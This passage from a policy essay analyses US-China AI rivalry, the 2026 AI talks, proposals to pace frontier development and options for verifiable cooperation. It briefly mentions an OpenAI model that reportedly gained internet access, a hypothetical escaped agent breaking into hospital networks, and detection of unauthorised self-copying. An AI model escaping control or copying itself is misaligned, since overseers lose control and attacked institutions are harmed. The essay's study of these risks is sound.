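People who favour a large American lead can argue that it would help cooperation, because a rival that cannot win has reason to accept terms and a dominant supplier can build its own safety standards into what it sells. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted Washington to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that, for this to work, China would have to let the lead grow without attacking. Washington would also have to want such a regime once it was ahead.

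The Cold War gives mixed support to the argument from strength. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had many more warheads, but the Cuban missile crisis the year before had frightened both. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size.

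The best example for supporters of negotiating from strength is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States began placing new missiles in western Europe in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. They later returned, and the treaty abolished all such land-based missiles on both sides. The American missiles were not the only cause, since a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted to spend less on arms, but they gave Washington something to trade. Chip controls could serve the same purpose only if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for concessions.

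The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a model for sharing ways to keep AI under control. Washington could offer the information without holding a dominant position, and if Moscow used it, Washington would benefit without having to inspect Soviet weapons.

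Nuclear exports are a better test of whether a supplier can spread its standards. Canada gave India a research reactor as development aid and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. Rival suppliers had found that strict conditions were of little use if a buyer could go to a more lenient seller.

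American AI exporters have the same problem, because a health ministry that dislikes American conditions can download a Chinese model that comes without them. The American programme does not currently require tests of how an exported model behaves, so American dominance would spread security standards more reliably than safety standards.

Strength could also produce restraint without an agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "threat of sabotage", in which each country goes slowly because it expects the other to disrupt a dangerous project. This works only if each can detect and disrupt the other's projects. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect uncontrolled superintelligence to be disastrous, rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate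 both risks as high for an American national project. They would rather countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development, even before agreeing to use it.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI before the Trump administration made winning the race its policy. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two governments later held talks in Geneva and agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons.

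Talks resumed slowly under President Trump. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue but the United States at first issued no similar statement. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that former American officials supported safety talks partly because the talks would offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That reasoning may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say little, as the fourth step of the critics' argument predicts.

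The clearest result came at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two measures. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

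Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. For example, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models days earlier, after one gained limited access to the internet, and the published terms do not specify whether such an event would warrant a message to Beijing.

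During the visit, Xi said that the two countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He urged them to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". China has an interest in saying this, since chip controls are one way the United States guards against China.

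Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day new American chip licensing rules took effect. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

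The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would be much broader than the earlier understanding about nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

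These events show that rivals who talk of a race can still negotiate, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' claim. Export promotion did not stop the talks either, since the Shenzhen meeting took place three days after Commerce designated its first 33 export packages. Supporters of strength can add that Xi kept talking while Washington tightened its chip controls.

The weaker claim that race framing limits what the talks can achieve is still plausible. The two governments have created a channel and made a military promise, but they have not publicly defined an incident or published the promise's text. But new negotiations often begin with vague promises, and the Biden administration, which also restricted chips, reached only a narrow understanding about nuclear weapons in its own talks. Better evidence would be a specific measure that negotiators on both sides wanted but one government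 dropped for fear of falling behind.

### Proposals to slow down

Some pressure for cooperation comes from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The letter's focus on tools resembles Barnett and Scher's off switch. A government unsure about slowing down could still support research into how to check that a rival had slowed down.

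In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A laboratory might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

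That waiting period could do more to help China catch up than a review before release would. A review would delay American laboratories only once, but Amodei's wait could delay them with every generation, because they could not use the newest model to help build the next. A laboratory that built two much stronger models a year would wait 120 to 180 days in total. The best Chinese model was only 93 days behind in December 2026, so American companies could lose their lead within a year if Chinese laboratories neither waited nor depended on copying American models.

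David Sacks raised a different objection, calling the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The objection has some merit because large companies can afford testing and evaluators more easily than small ones can. The waiting period, however, would fall mainly on the leaders and might help smaller companies catch up, though the leaders would keep their positions relative to one another if they all waited equally. A rule can benefit a company and also be good for safety, so Sacks's suspicion is more a reason to examine who would have to comply, and for how long, than a reason to reject the plan.

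### What rivals could share

Even governments that expect to keep competing could cooperate on matters that require them to reveal little. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they studied except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how AI systems work. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since cancelled the executive order that supplied much of the American position. It is also easier for governments to state similar positions than to let a rival check their compliance.

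The table lists possible areas of cooperation, roughly from the easiest to verify to the hardest.

| Area | What each side would disclose | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | A technique and how to test it | None, because the recipient can try it on its own models |
| Warnings of incidents | When it happened, what it affected and whether it is over | Regular test messages, and comparison with what victims report |
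| Tests for help with weapons or hacking | Results on an agreed test | Outside testers, using hardware that hides the model's weights |
| Limits on the largest training projects | The location, size and use of large data centres | Satellites, records of electricity and chips, auditors and whistleblowers |
| Human control of military decisions | A promise and general procedures | Inspection of command systems, which neither side is likely to allow |

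Sharing safety methods most resembles the Cold War exchange on permissive action links. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product or weapon. Laboratories could begin with narrower methods, such as ways to detect a model's attempts to copy itself without permission. Scientists from both countries have already named autonomous copying as one of their "red lines" in a statement at an unofficial meeting in Beijing.

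A channel for rival governments to report AI incidents to each other would matter most when an accident looked like an attack. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent, and the agent broke into American hospitals' computers. The Chinese government could report when the agent escaped, which networks it had reached and how to block it, without describing the model or its training. American officials might still suspect a deliberate attack, but they could check the report against the hospitals' records before responding.

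Testing for dangerous abilities is simple when a developer publishes its model's weights, since American officials can download a Chinese model and test it themselves. Testing a closed American model would require something like the confidential computing that IFP recommends for foreign buyers. Both governments would also have to guard the test questions, because good questions about biological weapons could help someone trying to make such a weapon.

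Limits on large training projects would reveal more. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to the difficulty of letting inspectors see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is easiest when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not yet integrated into the economy.

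AI in general meets neither condition. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents papers by experts who consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet.

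Katzke and Futerman are probably right that satellites could find data centres, but a building's size does not show what it is used for. The same data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. They suggest keeping training computers away from those used by the military, so that inspectors could visit without seeing military secrets. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

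Exports also complicate this kind of verification, because every large data centre sold abroad is another place to check. A limit on training in the United States and China would achieve little if companies could move the work to the Gulf. American companies will run the data centres for about two-thirds of the chips approved for Qatar, so Washington could require those companies to keep records of large training projects. For the remaining chips, it would need Qatar's agreement, which is easiest to get before the chips arrive.
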